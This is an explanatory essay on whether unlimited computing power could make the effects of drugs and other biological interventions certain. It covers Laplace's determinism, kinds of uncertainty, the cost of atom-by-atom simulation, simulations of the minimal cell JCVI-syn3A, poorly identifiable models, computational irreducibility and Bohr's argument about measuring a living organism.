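# Can superhuman computing power make the outcomes of biological interventions certain?

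## The argument for certainty, and what certainty would mean

An intervention is a deliberate change to a living organism, such as a drug, a gene edit, a transplant or a vaccine. Its outcome is the quantity or event that people want to predict, and a clear statement of it names a subject (a cell, a patient, a population) and a date. Biologists know a great deal about the molecules that drugs act on and much less about what drugs will do to a whole body. Hanin (2017), in *Why statistical inference from clinical trials is likely to generate false and irreproducible results*, calls this gap enormous and adds that nobody can yet tell whether a treatment under test will work for a given patient or what side effects it will have. Faster computers might seem to be the remedy, because if a body is a physical system and a machine can calculate with the laws of physics, then a machine with enough power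 ought to be able to work out the result of any intervention in advance.

### From Laplace's intelligence to four premises

In his 1814 *Essay on probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and is vast enough to analyse it all. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", in the future or the past. His model was astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its course, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759. Laplace writes that observation confirmed Clairaut's prediction. He thought the same regularity runs through everything, so that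 a single molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and the two look different only because of our ignorance.

He did not expect anyone to reach this position, from which he thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far. Nor did he prove that nature works this way. *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (2014) traces his claim to general philosophical principles, chiefly the principle that nothing happens without a cause that produces it. Laplace could not have derived the claim from mechanics, because the derivation needs a theorem about differential equations that mathematicians developed only later. Physicists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries also remained far from accounting for all phenomena with deterministic equations, as van Strien (2021) found in *Was physics ever deterministic?*

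Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) dispute the assumption that a superintelligent machine would have practically unlimited abilities, and they quote Laplace as one reason people make it. For a living body, the argument is as follows.

1. Organisms obey physical laws.
2. A machine can compute what those laws imply for a body.
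3. Someone can know the state of the body and its surroundings well enough. (The state is the full physical condition of an organism at one moment, down to whatever detail the prediction needs.)
4. The laws and the state together fix a single outcome.

Therefore enough computation gives certainty about the outcome.

More computing power bears directly only on premise 2. The rest concerns what nature is like and what people can find out about it.

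Premise 1 has few opponents, though people disagree about how much it implies. *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (Ellis 2020) includes an edited exchange on this question between the physicist Carlo Rovelli and the cosmologist George Ellis. Both accept that no organism breaks a physical law. Rovelli holds that whatever biologists describe in their own terms is also an arrangement of particles. For example, if people on two planets play chess with slightly different castling rules, they must have different memories and therefore different synapses, so any difference in how they play chess always comes with a difference in the arrangement of particles. Ellis replies that physics makes the workings of a brain possible but doesn't determine them, because learning keeps changing the structures within which the particles move, and new information keeps arriving from outside.

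Rovelli grants that outside influences matter and that the state of one body's particles isn't enough to fix its future, so premise 3 has to mention the surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the extreme case of a woman who stays outdoors a little longer because she notices a bright star. A month earlier, that starlight was still outside the solar system. The laws could fix her decision a month ahead only in combination with the state of everything within a light-month of her.

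On premise 4, Rovelli claims less than Laplace did. He holds, and says nearly all physicists hold, that the initial microphysical data fix the probability distribution of later outcomes, but not necessarily the outcome itself. Ellis objects that statistics are not enough, because individual events happen and need explaining. Neither position provides the single outcome that the argument for certainty requires.

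An outcome could be fixed in advance and still be impossible to predict. Determinism, in the encyclopedia's definition, is the thesis that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes the way things go thereafter. A deterministic world could still be unpredictable to everyone in it, and parts of an indeterministic world could be highly predictable. Chaos is one way a deterministic world could be unpredictable. In a chaotic system, a small error in the estimate of the starting state grows exponentially until, at the prediction horizon, it is as large as the quantity being predicted. Van Kampen (1991), in *Determinism and predictability*, argued that nobody can verify or falsify determinism, whereas predictability comes in degrees and can be studied case by case.

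### One injection and three questions

A woman with diabetes injects herself with a fast-acting insulin, the hormone that helps move sugar from the blood into the tissues. Will her blood sugar fall within the hour? How much will it fall? Will she be free of complications, such as eye or kidney damage, in twenty years?

The questions get harder in that order. A fall in blood sugar is a coarse outcome, meaning that many different microscopic histories lead to it, so a predictor could be wrong about almost every molecule in her body and still be right about the fall. In Rovelli's similar example, the word "smoking" covers a huge collection of particle arrangements, many of which evolve into arrangements we call a person with cancer. The size of the fall depends on the dose, where the needle went in, what she has eaten and how her tissues respond that day. What happens to her over twenty years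 also depends on her habits, infections and later treatments, most of which have not happened yet. Another question is what the injection itself did for her. This is the individual treatment effect, the difference between what happens to her with the insulin and what would have happened without it.

We can now give her doctor a machine with superhuman computing power. Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of compute, memory and bandwidth, that is still bound by physical law. This section needs only the computing half of that definition, which leaves out several things that people tend to associate with such a machine, including extra data and better instruments. The machine has only the data that someone has collected. If nobody recorded the patient's lunch, more computing can't recover it unless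 the lunch left a trace in other recorded data. Connecting a glucose meter to a large computer also doesn't make its readings more precise.

The power to act is also separate from the power to predict. An automatic pump can check her glucose every few minutes and adjust the dose to correct errors as they appear. This can keep her blood sugar within a range that nobody could have predicted for a single fixed dose. That may help her more than a forecast would, but it is different from predicting the effect of one dose, because the intervention is now a long series of doses, each depending on the last reading.

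### Certainty and its substitutes

A stated outcome is certain if its probability is one. By that standard, even the easy question about the insulin has no certain answer, because the vial may have spoiled in a hot car or a large lunch may require more insulin than the dose provides. People usually want practical certainty, which means a stated error rate low enough for the decision at hand, such as one in a million. The right rate depends on who is deciding. One in a million would satisfy almost any patient about today's injection, but a regulator who oversees a billion injections a year would have to expect a thousand failures.

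A program can have high accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, and still miss the cases that matter. If a drug causes a severe reaction in one patient in a thousand, a program that always predicts "no reaction" is right 99.9 per cent of the time but never identifies a patient in danger. Noise in the measurements also limits the score any predictor can reach. When repeated readings of the same drop of blood disagree, no forecast can match all of them. The best possible score on such data is called the noise ceiling.

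A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 90 per cent chance happen nine times in ten. Someone who says "50 per cent" before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but cannot predict any of the tosses. Calibration also does not require understanding. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) cites a 1998 result by Foster that a forecaster can achieve it even when an adversary chooses the sequence of events. A calibrated 90 per cent for the twenty-year question would be useful to the patient, but she would still have a one in ten chance of the other result.

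### Why the same event can be uncertain for different reasons

Reducible, or "epistemic", uncertainty is the part that more data, better measurement, better theory or more computation would remove. Irreducible, or "aleatoric", uncertainty would remain for any predictor bound by the laws of physics.

A coin flip involves both kinds of uncertainty, at least on the textbook account. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes someone who has been handed a coin and does not know whether it is fair. After a thousand flips she would be nearly sure, but she still would not know how the next flip will land, so the textbook account treats that flip as irreducible chance. But the coin is a solid object with a speed and a spin. Experiments by Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, showed that a coin lands the same way each time if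 the start of the toss is precisely controlled and nothing interferes. Measurement and calculation can therefore remove the uncertainty about the next flip that would remain after a thousand more flips.

The order of a shuffled deck is fixed once the dealer stops shuffling, so a player who is uncertain about the top card is ignorant of an existing fact. The player can learn the card by looking at it, but no computer, however large, can work it out unless someone watched the shuffle.

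On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, however, even the fullest possible description of a radium atom gives only the probability that it will decay within a given span of time. Some physicists prefer deterministic versions of the theory, and in 1952 David Bohm worked out one in which every particle always has a definite position and velocity. But under a suitable assumption about the initial spread of those positions and velocities, Bohm's theory predicts the same experimental results as the standard one. The decay may therefore have a hidden cause, but nobody could use that cause to predict when it will happen. Premise 4 could be true and the uncertainty still irreducible.

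The deck shows why "more data" is too loose a phrase. Young makes the point with a construction that amounts to this: one coin lies hidden under a cup, and someone tosses another coin on the table a million times. The tosses reveal nothing about the hidden coin, and lifting the cup reveals everything. In the standard notation, the uncertainty about an answer Y, given data D, splits into two terms:

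H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

J is the hidden fact, in this case which way up the coin under the cup is. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about Y that would remain if we learned J, and the second is the amount we would learn about Y from J. For the hidden coin, the first term is zero and the second is one bit, so the total is one bit. The second term stays at one bit after any number of tosses on the table. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the kind of data one may collect. Some uncertainty can be reduced with more of the same data, and some can be reduced only with data from a different source. For example, records of a million other patients won't show whether this patient skipped lunch today, but she could tell us.

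To estimate how much uncertainty more data could remove, engineers often train several neural networks on the same task and measure how much their predictions disagree. Young proves that under some kinds of training the disagreement shrinks to zero while the reducible uncertainty stays the same. In the hidden coin example, all the networks learn to predict a 50% chance of heads, so their agreement makes the uncertainty look like pure chance.

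People who build models also use "irreducible" in a weaker sense than the one above. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) give the engineers' rule that an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if she does not. Noise in one model may therefore be structure in a richer one, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out, and *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can shrink the supposedly irreducible part. Usage is unsettled even for the error left when a model is too crude. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes one school that calls this error irreducible because no amount of data removes it, and another that calls it reducible because a better model would.

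Apparent noise in biology can come from a missing variable. Dougherty and Shmulevich (2012), in *On the Limitations of Biological Knowledge*, discuss a model of four genes around p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. Each gene is on or off, and fixed rules determine its next setting. If only the gene Mdm2 is on and the cell's DNA is intact, all four genes are off at the next step. If only Mdm2 is on but both strands of the DNA have broken, the gene ATM turns on. An observer who cannot see the damage would see the same state lead sometimes to one outcome and sometimes to the other, and would reasonably call it random, although the model contains no chance. The engineers' rule is too weak here, because the question about unlimited computing power is what any predictor could know. Variation that a hidden input explains is therefore reducible, even if it looks random to the people who study it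 today.

### Is a patient's response partly chance?

Researchers who write about clinical trials disagree about whether real patients resemble the p53 model or the radium atom. Hanin calls this the "determinism vs chance dilemma" and argues that medical researchers have mostly slipped into treating every health event as a matter of chance because their statistical methods require it. The choice affects how many observations researchers need. One observation is enough to detect a response that is not random, but estimating the probability of a random response takes a large number.

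Hanin finds strong support for determinism in basic science. Drugs act through biochemical systems that behave much like machines, following the differential equations of chemical kinetics. Starting concentrations, rate constants and surrounding conditions are enough to predict later states with great accuracy. Cells copy their genomes very faithfully, and thresholds and feedback loops keep bodily functions steady when conditions fluctuate. Hanin accepts that random quantum events underlie these processes, but argues that they average out in such large numbers that anyone who invokes chance must explain how it reappears at the level of the whole patient.

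Radiation is his example of a treatment for which such an account exists. A single particle deposits a random amount of energy, and if its track passes close enough to a cell's DNA, it can kill the cell or cause a mutation that leads to cancer. Molecular noise is another possible route from microscopic chance to a large effect. It is the random variation in a cell that arises because reactions happen one molecule at a time, often with few molecules.

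Most cases are less clear than these. Hanin discusses women who have had surgery for early breast cancer. Whether the disease returns can depend on how long small clusters of tumour cells stay dormant elsewhere in the body, and an infection, an injury, stress or an unrelated operation may wake them. Doctors can observe hardly any of this. A relapse that looks like bad luck may have had definite causes, some of them outside the patient's body when the prediction was made.

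Hanin proposes a test for some treatments: if a patient falls ill repeatedly and the same dose cures her each time, her response is probably deterministic. The test is weaker than it looks, because a drug that cures with a probability of 0.9 on each occasion would still produce five cures in a row 59 per cent of the time. A failure on the sixth occasion would not establish chance either, because the patient is never in quite the same state twice. More observations would not always settle the question, since deterministic and indeterministic models can fit the same observations, as Werndl discusses in *Determinism and Indeterminism*. Hanin advises researchers to follow the biomedical evidence about the disease and the treatment and, where it is inconclusive, to build both deterministic and indeterministic models and compare the results.

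The woman with diabetes faces the same problem on a small scale. Suppose a dose lowers her blood sugar by 60 milligrams per decilitre on Monday and the same dose lowers it by only 35 on Tuesday. Nobody can tell from those two numbers whether her body responded partly at random or whether the difference arose because she walked home on Monday and took the bus on Tuesday.

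## Whether an organism could be computed

Suppose the doctor treating the woman with diabetes had a list of the position and velocity of every atom in her body on Monday morning, leaving aside whether anyone could compile one. Only the calculation would remain, and according to premise 2, a machine could do it. The program could simulate every atom or use a simpler model of her body that leaves out nearly all of them.

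### The cost of following every atom

Molecular dynamics is the usual method for simulating how atoms move. The program stores each atom's position and velocity. It adds up the forces on each atom from its chemical bonds and the atoms around it, calculates the acceleration using Newton's second law, updates the positions and velocities for a tiny step in time, and repeats. The step can be no longer than about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), because a hydrogen atom vibrates against its bonded neighbour about once every ten femtoseconds and a longer step would not track that motion accurately.

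A body of 70 kilograms contains about 7×10^27 atoms, according to Jefferson Lab's *How many atoms are in the human body?* An atom in water has some 400 others within a nanometre, so 1,000 operations per atom and step is a modest allowance for adding up the forces. One second of life then costs

7×10^27 atoms × 10^15 steps × 10^3 operations = 7×10^45 operations.

A machine that does 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need about 2×10^20 years, more than ten billion times the age of the universe. Simulating one second in the life of a typical bacterium, which has about 10^11 atoms, would take 10^29 operations, or about 3,000 years on the same machine.

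Real simulations need more computation than this rule of thumb suggests. Sanbonmatsu (2024), in *Supercomputing in the biological sciences*, estimates that a machine ten times faster would take about 10^16 years, a million times the lifetime of the Sun, to simulate ten days of one cell's life. The rule of thumb gives only 3×10^11 years for a cell of 10^14 atoms. Sanbonmatsu extrapolated from simulations run on supercomputers, where calculating the electric forces between distant atoms adds a great deal of work, so the allowance of 1,000 operations is probably too low.

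By 2024 the largest simulations contained about a billion atoms. Researchers had simulated a single gene with the proteins it wraps around, a coronavirus particle and pieces of a cell's interior, but only for a few nanoseconds each. The supercomputer that simulated a whole virus would have to be ten billion times faster to follow it for three hours.

Short simulations can also mislead. The ribosome, the structure in which cells build proteins, has a few million atoms, and its important movements take between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Sanbonmatsu estimates that the longest possible simulation covers about one millisecond, but a proper sample would need at least one second in total. If a hundred short runs agree, researchers may conclude that they have seen everything the molecule does, and then find on a faster computer that longer runs give a different result.

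### How much of this physics forbids

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3×10^-21 joules. An operation on ordinary 64-bit numbers overwrites 64 bits, so 7×10^45 operations release at least 1.3×10^27 joules. The Sun, which gives off 3.8×10^26 joules every second, takes about 3.4 seconds to release that much. The table applies the same arithmetic to the periods covered by the three questions about the woman's insulin.

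| What the program follows | Operations | Time at 10^18 operations a second | Minimum energy at room temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bacterium for one second | 10^29 | 3,000 years | 5,000 kilowatt-hours |
| A person for one second | 7×10^45 | 2×10^20 years | 3 seconds of the Sun's output |
| A person for one hour | 2.5×10^49 | 8×10^23 years | 3 hours of the Sun's output |
| A person for twenty years | 4×10^54 | 10^29 years | 70 years of the Sun's output |

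Today's best supercomputers use about a hundred million times more energy per operation than Landauer's minimum. At that efficiency, computing one second of a person's life would take more energy than the Sun emits in ten years.

These limits do not make the computation impossible. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, provided it keeps enough of a record to run the calculation backwards. Memory is a smaller problem than energy. Six 64-bit numbers describe the position and velocity of one atom, so a memory that held one bit per atom could store this information for every atom in a person and weigh less than 30 tonnes. A civilisation that could capture most of a star's light would have enough energy for the calculation, and one that only had much better computers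 than ours would have enough for a bacterium.

This estimate of the computing needed covers a single run, which simulates one history from one list of starting conditions. Finding out how often a dose of insulin would fail if that list were slightly wrong would take thousands of runs.

### Why an exact quantum calculation is worse

Molecular dynamics treats atoms as small balls that attract and repel one another according to fixed formulas. In its ordinary form, it can't simulate a chemical bond breaking, and a living body constantly breaks and makes bonds. Sanbonmatsu notes that such reactions require quantum mechanical calculations and leaves them out of one of her estimates, which covers one second in the life of the human genome.

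The exact quantum description grows much faster than the classical one as particles are added. An electron's spin, for example, has two basic states, and describing it takes two numbers called amplitudes, whose squared sizes give the probabilities of finding it in each state. Two electrons need four amplitudes, one for each combination of their states, and n electrons need 2^n. Each extra particle therefore doubles the work, whereas in molecular dynamics it takes roughly twice as many atoms to do that. Fifty particles need about 10^15 amplitudes, which would fill 18 petabytes of memory. Three hundred need about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80. One molecule of insulin has about 3,000 electrons, and an exact description must include their positions as well as their spins.

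Chemists therefore approximate by treating most electrons as moving in the average field of the others and reserving the most demanding calculations for the few in bonds that are changing. Maimon (2018) goes further in *Computational Theory of Biological Function I*, arguing that biology is classical, so that positions and velocities are more than enough to predict what an organism does. That may be right for most purposes, but someone would have to show it for each outcome, because an approximation with an unknown error can't support a claim of certainty.

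A quantum computer would avoid the exponential growth in computing resources. It stores information in two-state quantum systems called qubits, and n qubits already have 2^n amplitudes, so the amplitudes don't have to be stored individually. The number of operations then grows at a manageable rate with the number of particles and the length of time simulated. The television series *Devs* depicts an extreme version of this idea, a quantum computer that could reconstruct the distant past and project the future. Chemistry World's *Molecular dynamics used to simulate 100 million atoms* calls that premise somewhat absurd at face value, and adds that it remains to be seen what quantum computers will do for molecular simulation. Simulating a whole person would take at least one qubit for each relevant particle.

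A quantum computer would also have a limitation that more qubits could not fix. Reading it gives a single result, with a probability that the amplitudes determine, and not the amplitudes themselves. If a perfect quantum computer repeatedly simulated a radium atom over one half-life, the atom would decay in about half the runs. The user would learn the right probability but not whether the real atom will decay in that time.

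### Leaving most of the atoms out

In the comet calculation that impressed Laplace, Clairaut treated the comet and the planets as single points rather than following their atoms. Sanbonmatsu notes that Newton likewise got the Earth's orbit nearly right while ignoring its oceans, atmosphere and life. In biology, coarse-grained simulations replace groups of atoms with single beads. One bead in a chromosome model may represent 100,000 letters of DNA. Simulating that much DNA and the surrounding water in full would involve about a billion atoms.

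A simulation with less detail can even be more accurate. How tightly a drug binds to its target depends on the difference between a large energy term and a large entropy term, which nearly cancel. The entropy depends on how many shapes the molecules take, and a fully detailed simulation is too slow to sample more than a few. A less detailed, or coarse-grained, simulation gets each shape slightly wrong but samples far more, so it can estimate the entropy better.

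What a modeller can safely leave out depends on the question. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* that a mechanical model of the heart may describe blood flow well but still get heart disease wrong because it contains no genes. Dougherty and Shmulevich describe the choice as a trade-off between a model that people can calculate with and one that predicts well, and they advise deciding what to cut based on the model's purpose. Their model of the genes around p53 omits the gene CHK2 because including it would double the number of states the network can be in. The smaller network still captures the main behaviour of p53.

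A network of 40 genes, each on or off, has 2^40 states, about a trillion. The table of probabilities for moving from each state to every other has about 10^24 entries, and Dougherty and Shmulevich say that calculating the network's long-run behaviour is intractable. If simple rules determine each gene's next setting, a program can still follow the network from one starting point with very little computation, and repeat the run to see how often each result occurs. Ten thousand runs are enough to estimate a probability to within about one percentage point. Researchers handle most models that include chance this way, but the result is an estimate of a probability.

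### Simulating the simplest cell

The best test of the simplified route is the bacterium JCVI-syn3A, whose genome biologists have cut to fewer than 500 genes. It is about 400 nanometres across and contains perhaps three billion atoms. Following those atoms through its 105-minute life cycle would still take the 10^18-operation machine more than half a million years. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* accordingly describes the method as covering short periods of a cell's cycle. Coarse-grained models of the cell are also limited. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes one with 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 small molecules, packed into a sphere with half the cell's real diameter and so an eighth of its volume.

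In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) instead simulated the whole cycle with a model of reactions and movements. The simulated cell takes in nutrients, reads its genes, builds proteins, copies its chromosome, grows and divides, and its molecules have positions in space. Different methods simulate different processes and exchange results. For example, how fast the cell copies its chromosome depends on how many DNA building blocks its simulated metabolism has produced. Some events happen at random, so no two simulated cells are the same, and the researchers predict both what daughter cells will be like on average and how much they will differ.

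The team ran 50 simulations on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). Each ran for four to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), and together they used 15,000 GPU-hours. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* identifies the chips as NVIDIA A100s. Simulating chromosome replication nearly doubled the running time until co-author Andrew Maytin ran that part on a separate processor.

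The results match several measurements of real cells, including their doubling time, the lifetime of their messenger RNA and the number of ribosomes they contain. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports that the simulated cell cycle came within two minutes of the real one on average. It also reports that the team repeatedly used experiments to guide and refine the simulations. Images of real cells also constrained how the simulated cell grows. Some of the agreement is therefore a fit to known data, which is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

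Two earlier models of the same cell reproduced the way the real bacterium's DNA spreads through the whole interior. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* objects that they left out the proteins of the cell's interior and the electric forces between molecules. The modelers placed the ribosomes where experiments had found them and then assembled the DNA in the remaining space. This built the result into the models, because nothing else was there to keep the DNA from filling that space.

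All of these comparisons concern an undisturbed cell. An earlier, simpler model of the same bacterium, which covers only its metabolism, has been tested on one kind of intervention, the disruption of single genes. Researchers break genes one at a time by inserting stray DNA and record which cells survive. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* compares the model's predictions with such an experiment and gives a Matthews correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In the experiment, 92 per cent of the genes in the model were essential or nearly so, so a program that called every gene essential would be right about 92 per cent of them but score zero. A score of 0.59 means that the model captures a good deal about the metabolism of the simplest cell anyone has built, but is still wrong about a fair number of single-gene changes.

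More computing would not have corrected many of those errors. The same paper identifies 30 essential genes whose function is unclear. The J. Craig Venter Institute, where the bacterium comes from, lists 92 of the bacterium's 452 genes (20 per cent) as unclear in function, compared with 38 per cent in the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. *Recent methods from statistical inference and machine learning to improve integrative modeling* (2024) reports that nobody has the reaction rates of all the proteins even in this cell, or the concentrations of molecules in its different parts, and that many available measurements are averages over populations of cells.

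Suppose someone filled those gaps for a human being, and the computation needed grew only in proportion to volume. A person has about 2×10^18 times the volume of this bacterium. At 300 GPU-hours per cell cycle, simulating 105 minutes of the woman's life would take a billion GPUs about 70 million years. This is roughly a trillion times less computation than following her atoms on the same chips, but still infeasible. Models can be much less detailed, though. Models of blood sugar that describe whole tissues with a dozen equations run on a phone. They need very little computation, and the difficulty is knowing which equations and numbers to use.

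### When different models fit the same data

A simplified model contains numbers that nobody can calculate from basic physics, such as how fast a cell makes a particular protein. Modellers choose values that make the model match their measurements, but very different values often match equally well.

If a liver cell makes insulin receptors at a rate of a per hour and loses them at a rate of b per hour for each receptor it has, the number of receptors settles at a/b. Suppose a biologist counts 100. Her count fits production of 10 an hour with a loss rate of 0.1, but it also fits production of 1,000 an hour with a loss rate of 10. If a drug then halves production, the cell will have about 95 receptors after an hour in the first case and about 50 in the second. A computer could find every pair of rates that gives 100, but no amount of computing power could show which pair is correct, because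 they all fit her count equally well. She could distinguish these two cases by counting again an hour after the drug is given.

Modellers say that a and b are not identifiable from the first count. Models with dozens of parameters usually have a less clear-cut form of the problem, in which the data fix a few combinations of parameters tightly and the rest very loosely. The physicist James Sethna and his colleagues found this pattern in many published models of cells and called such models "sloppy". Near the best fit, the mismatch between model and data grows roughly as

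mismatch ≈ ½ (λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + λ₃x₃² + …)

Each x is a shift along one combination of parameters, and its λ measures how quickly the fit worsens with that shift. The remaining uncertainty about a combination is proportional to 1/√λ. In a sloppy model the largest λ may be a million times the smallest, so the data determine the best-known combination a thousand times more precisely than the worst-known one.

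A model's mechanisms can be as hard to identify as its numbers. Researchers have several explanations of how a bacterium separates its two chromosomes before it divides. Protein complexes may push the DNA out into loops, ribosomes may crowd it to the sides, and the DNA chains may separate because there are more possible arrangements in which they are apart than mixed. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* says that how much each such mechanism contributes is still being worked out, and that different combinations can be sufficient under different conditions. Two models with different mechanisms could therefore both show a cell dividing normally but predict different effects from a drug against the looping proteins.

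A sloppy model can still make firm predictions. In the receptor example, both versions of the cell end up with 50 receptors if the drug continues, because the final number depends only on the ratio of a to b, which the first count fixed. So the biologist could confidently predict next week's count without being able to predict how it will change over the next hour. The reverse can also happen, and the only way to find out which predictions are firm is to check each one across all the parameter values that fit the data.

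When the right model is unknown, a fast computer can run millions of versions of a model, identify the predictions they share, and find the experiment that would best distinguish them. Dougherty and Shmulevich describe a method for choosing a treatment in this situation. The researcher keeps a class of candidate models and looks for the treatment that does reasonably well on all of them, or that has the best worst-case result. The method protects against a wrong model only if the class contains one that is close enough to the truth, and no calculation within the class can establish that it does.

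### Processes without shortcuts

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has proposed a more general obstacle, which he calls computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to go through it step by step. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that this may explain why biology has so few formulas like those of physics. An astronomer can use an equation to find a planet's position on a given date without calculating its position on every earlier day, but there may be no such shortcut for organisms.

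Wolfram's best-known example is a program called rule 30, which works on a row of black and white squares. The colour of each square in the next row depends on the square directly above it and that square's two neighbours. The new square is black if the left neighbour is black and the other two are white, or if the left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. Starting from a single black square, the rule produces a pattern that looks random. *Causality, Information and Biological Computation* (Zenil, Schmidt and Tegnér, 2015) reports that nobody has found a significant shortcut for computing this pattern. To find the colour of a square in row 1,000, a program works through the rows above it.

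A computer can fill in the squares in less than a thousandth of a second, while a person working by hand needs months. Irreducibility means that the steps have to happen, but it doesn't limit how fast. Even if an organism were irreducible, a simulation that ran faster than the organism could give the result first. Simulations of JCVI-syn3A are currently slower than the cell itself. A 105-minute cycle takes four to six days to compute, which is about 55 to 80 times as long. Better chips and programs could plausibly close a gap of that size. Simulating a whole person atom by atom, faster than life, would take more than 7×10^45 operations per second, so the question is again how much computing power is available.

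It is also unclear how much of biology is irreducible. Lawrence and colleagues say that how far natural systems allow shortcuts is not well understood, and that failing to find a shortcut after a hard search does not prove that none exists. They give protein folding as an example of something that has been difficult to predict from its parts, yet AI systems now predict the final shape of many proteins without simulating the folding, using a shortcut learned from examples. A process may also have an easy shortcut to its overall result even if it has none to its details.

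### Undecidability and questions with a deadline

Some authors make the stronger claim that the behaviour of organisms is undecidable. The idea of undecidability comes from Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will finish or run for ever. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a second program that gives its own code to the checker and does the opposite of the answer. It would run for ever if the answer was "finishes" and stop if the answer was "runs for ever". The checker would be wrong about this second program, so no such checker can exist.

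Zenil and colleagues conclude that testing is unavoidable, and expect biological phenomena to be subject to the same limits because nature contains systems that can compute. Maimon argues that cells carry out general computation, using molecules as memory, and that a general biological system is therefore "unpredictable in the strongest possible way". He adds that randomness does not make such a system predictable, because random computation is undecidable too.

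Turing's theorem concerns what a program will do in unlimited time, but anyone can find out whether a program will finish within a million steps by running it for that long. Maimon himself writes that predicting the behaviour of a general algorithm at time t takes a computation of time t, which implies that a finite computation can answer any question with a time limit. All three questions about the woman's insulin have a time limit. A simulation of her body would need a finite number of steps to reach the end of the hour and show whether her blood sugar had fallen.

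If the simulation includes chance events, the answer becomes a probability, which can still be computed if there is a deadline. When the program makes a limited number of random choices before the deadline, a large enough computer can go through every combination of them and add up the probabilities of those in which her blood sugar falls. If the result is 0.97, that is the exact probability of a fall, but it doesn't prove that her blood sugar will fall.

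The theorem also has limited bearing on a particular body. It rules out any single method that works for all programs, but many individual programs are still easy to predict, including some that run forever. It applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with a fixed amount of memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle an observer can always find out which it will do. Maimon assumes that an organism's memory is effectively infinite. A person's memory is very large, but she has a finite number of atoms and lives for about 80 years.

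This defence of premise 2 assumes that a computer can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy. Most physicists who work on the question expect that it can, but nobody has proved it. Setting a deadline also doesn't reduce the computation needed. A version of Turing's argument with a time limit shows that, for some programs, no general method can find the result after a given number of steps much faster than running them for that many steps.

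Undecidability would matter more for a question with no time limit. A company that wants to release an engineered bacterium into a river might ask whether any of the bacterium's descendants will ever become dangerous. If the river could support life without limit, there might be no general method for answering that. If a regulator asked only about the next twenty years, a calculation could in principle give an answer, at least as a probability, but it would have to model the river as well as the bacterium.

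## Whether the state of an organism could be known well enough

Knowing the position and speed of every atom in a body would require measuring that body. In 1932 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued that an experiment locating all of an animal's atoms would disturb them so strongly that the animal would die. Anyone who studies a live animal must therefore accept some uncertainty about its physical condition. Bohr made this argument at a congress on light therapy in Copenhagen, and *Nature* published his lecture the following year as *Light and Life*. Science-Education-Research's *life is like the quantum of action* quotes a strict version of the claim, that any experiment describing an organism's workings in terms of atomic physics "will be incompatible with the display of life".

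### Bohr's mistake and Elsasser's addition

According to *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics*, Bohr concluded from this that biologists should accept life as an elementary fact, much as physicists had accepted the quantum of action, the indivisible unit in atomic processes that classical mechanics cannot explain. That view has not held up well. Max Delbrück, a young physicist who had worked in Bohr's laboratory, moved into biology and helped to start the research that explained heredity through ordinary chemistry. Biologists could study DNA taken from dead cells because DNA works the same way in other cells.

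*Uncertainty principle of genetic information in a living cell* (Strippoli, Canaider and colleagues, 2005) points out that Bohr, in his 1962 lecture "Light and Life Revisited", no longer mentioned any conflict between describing an organism scientifically and keeping it alive. He still held that biology's task could not be to account for the motion of every atom, according to *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025).

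For prediction, Bohr's narrower claim about measurement matters more than his claim about explanation. Researchers can apply a mechanism learned from one animal to others, but they would have to measure the positions of atoms in each animal separately. To calculate atom by atom what insulin will do to the woman with diabetes, they would need to know the state of her own body. Her body also keeps exchanging atoms with its surroundings, so they would have to include the air she is about to breathe. In a passage that *Megascopic Quantum Phenomena* (2020) quotes, Bohr calls a full account of an organism's continually exchanged atoms infeasible, quite apart from the harm that the measurement would do.

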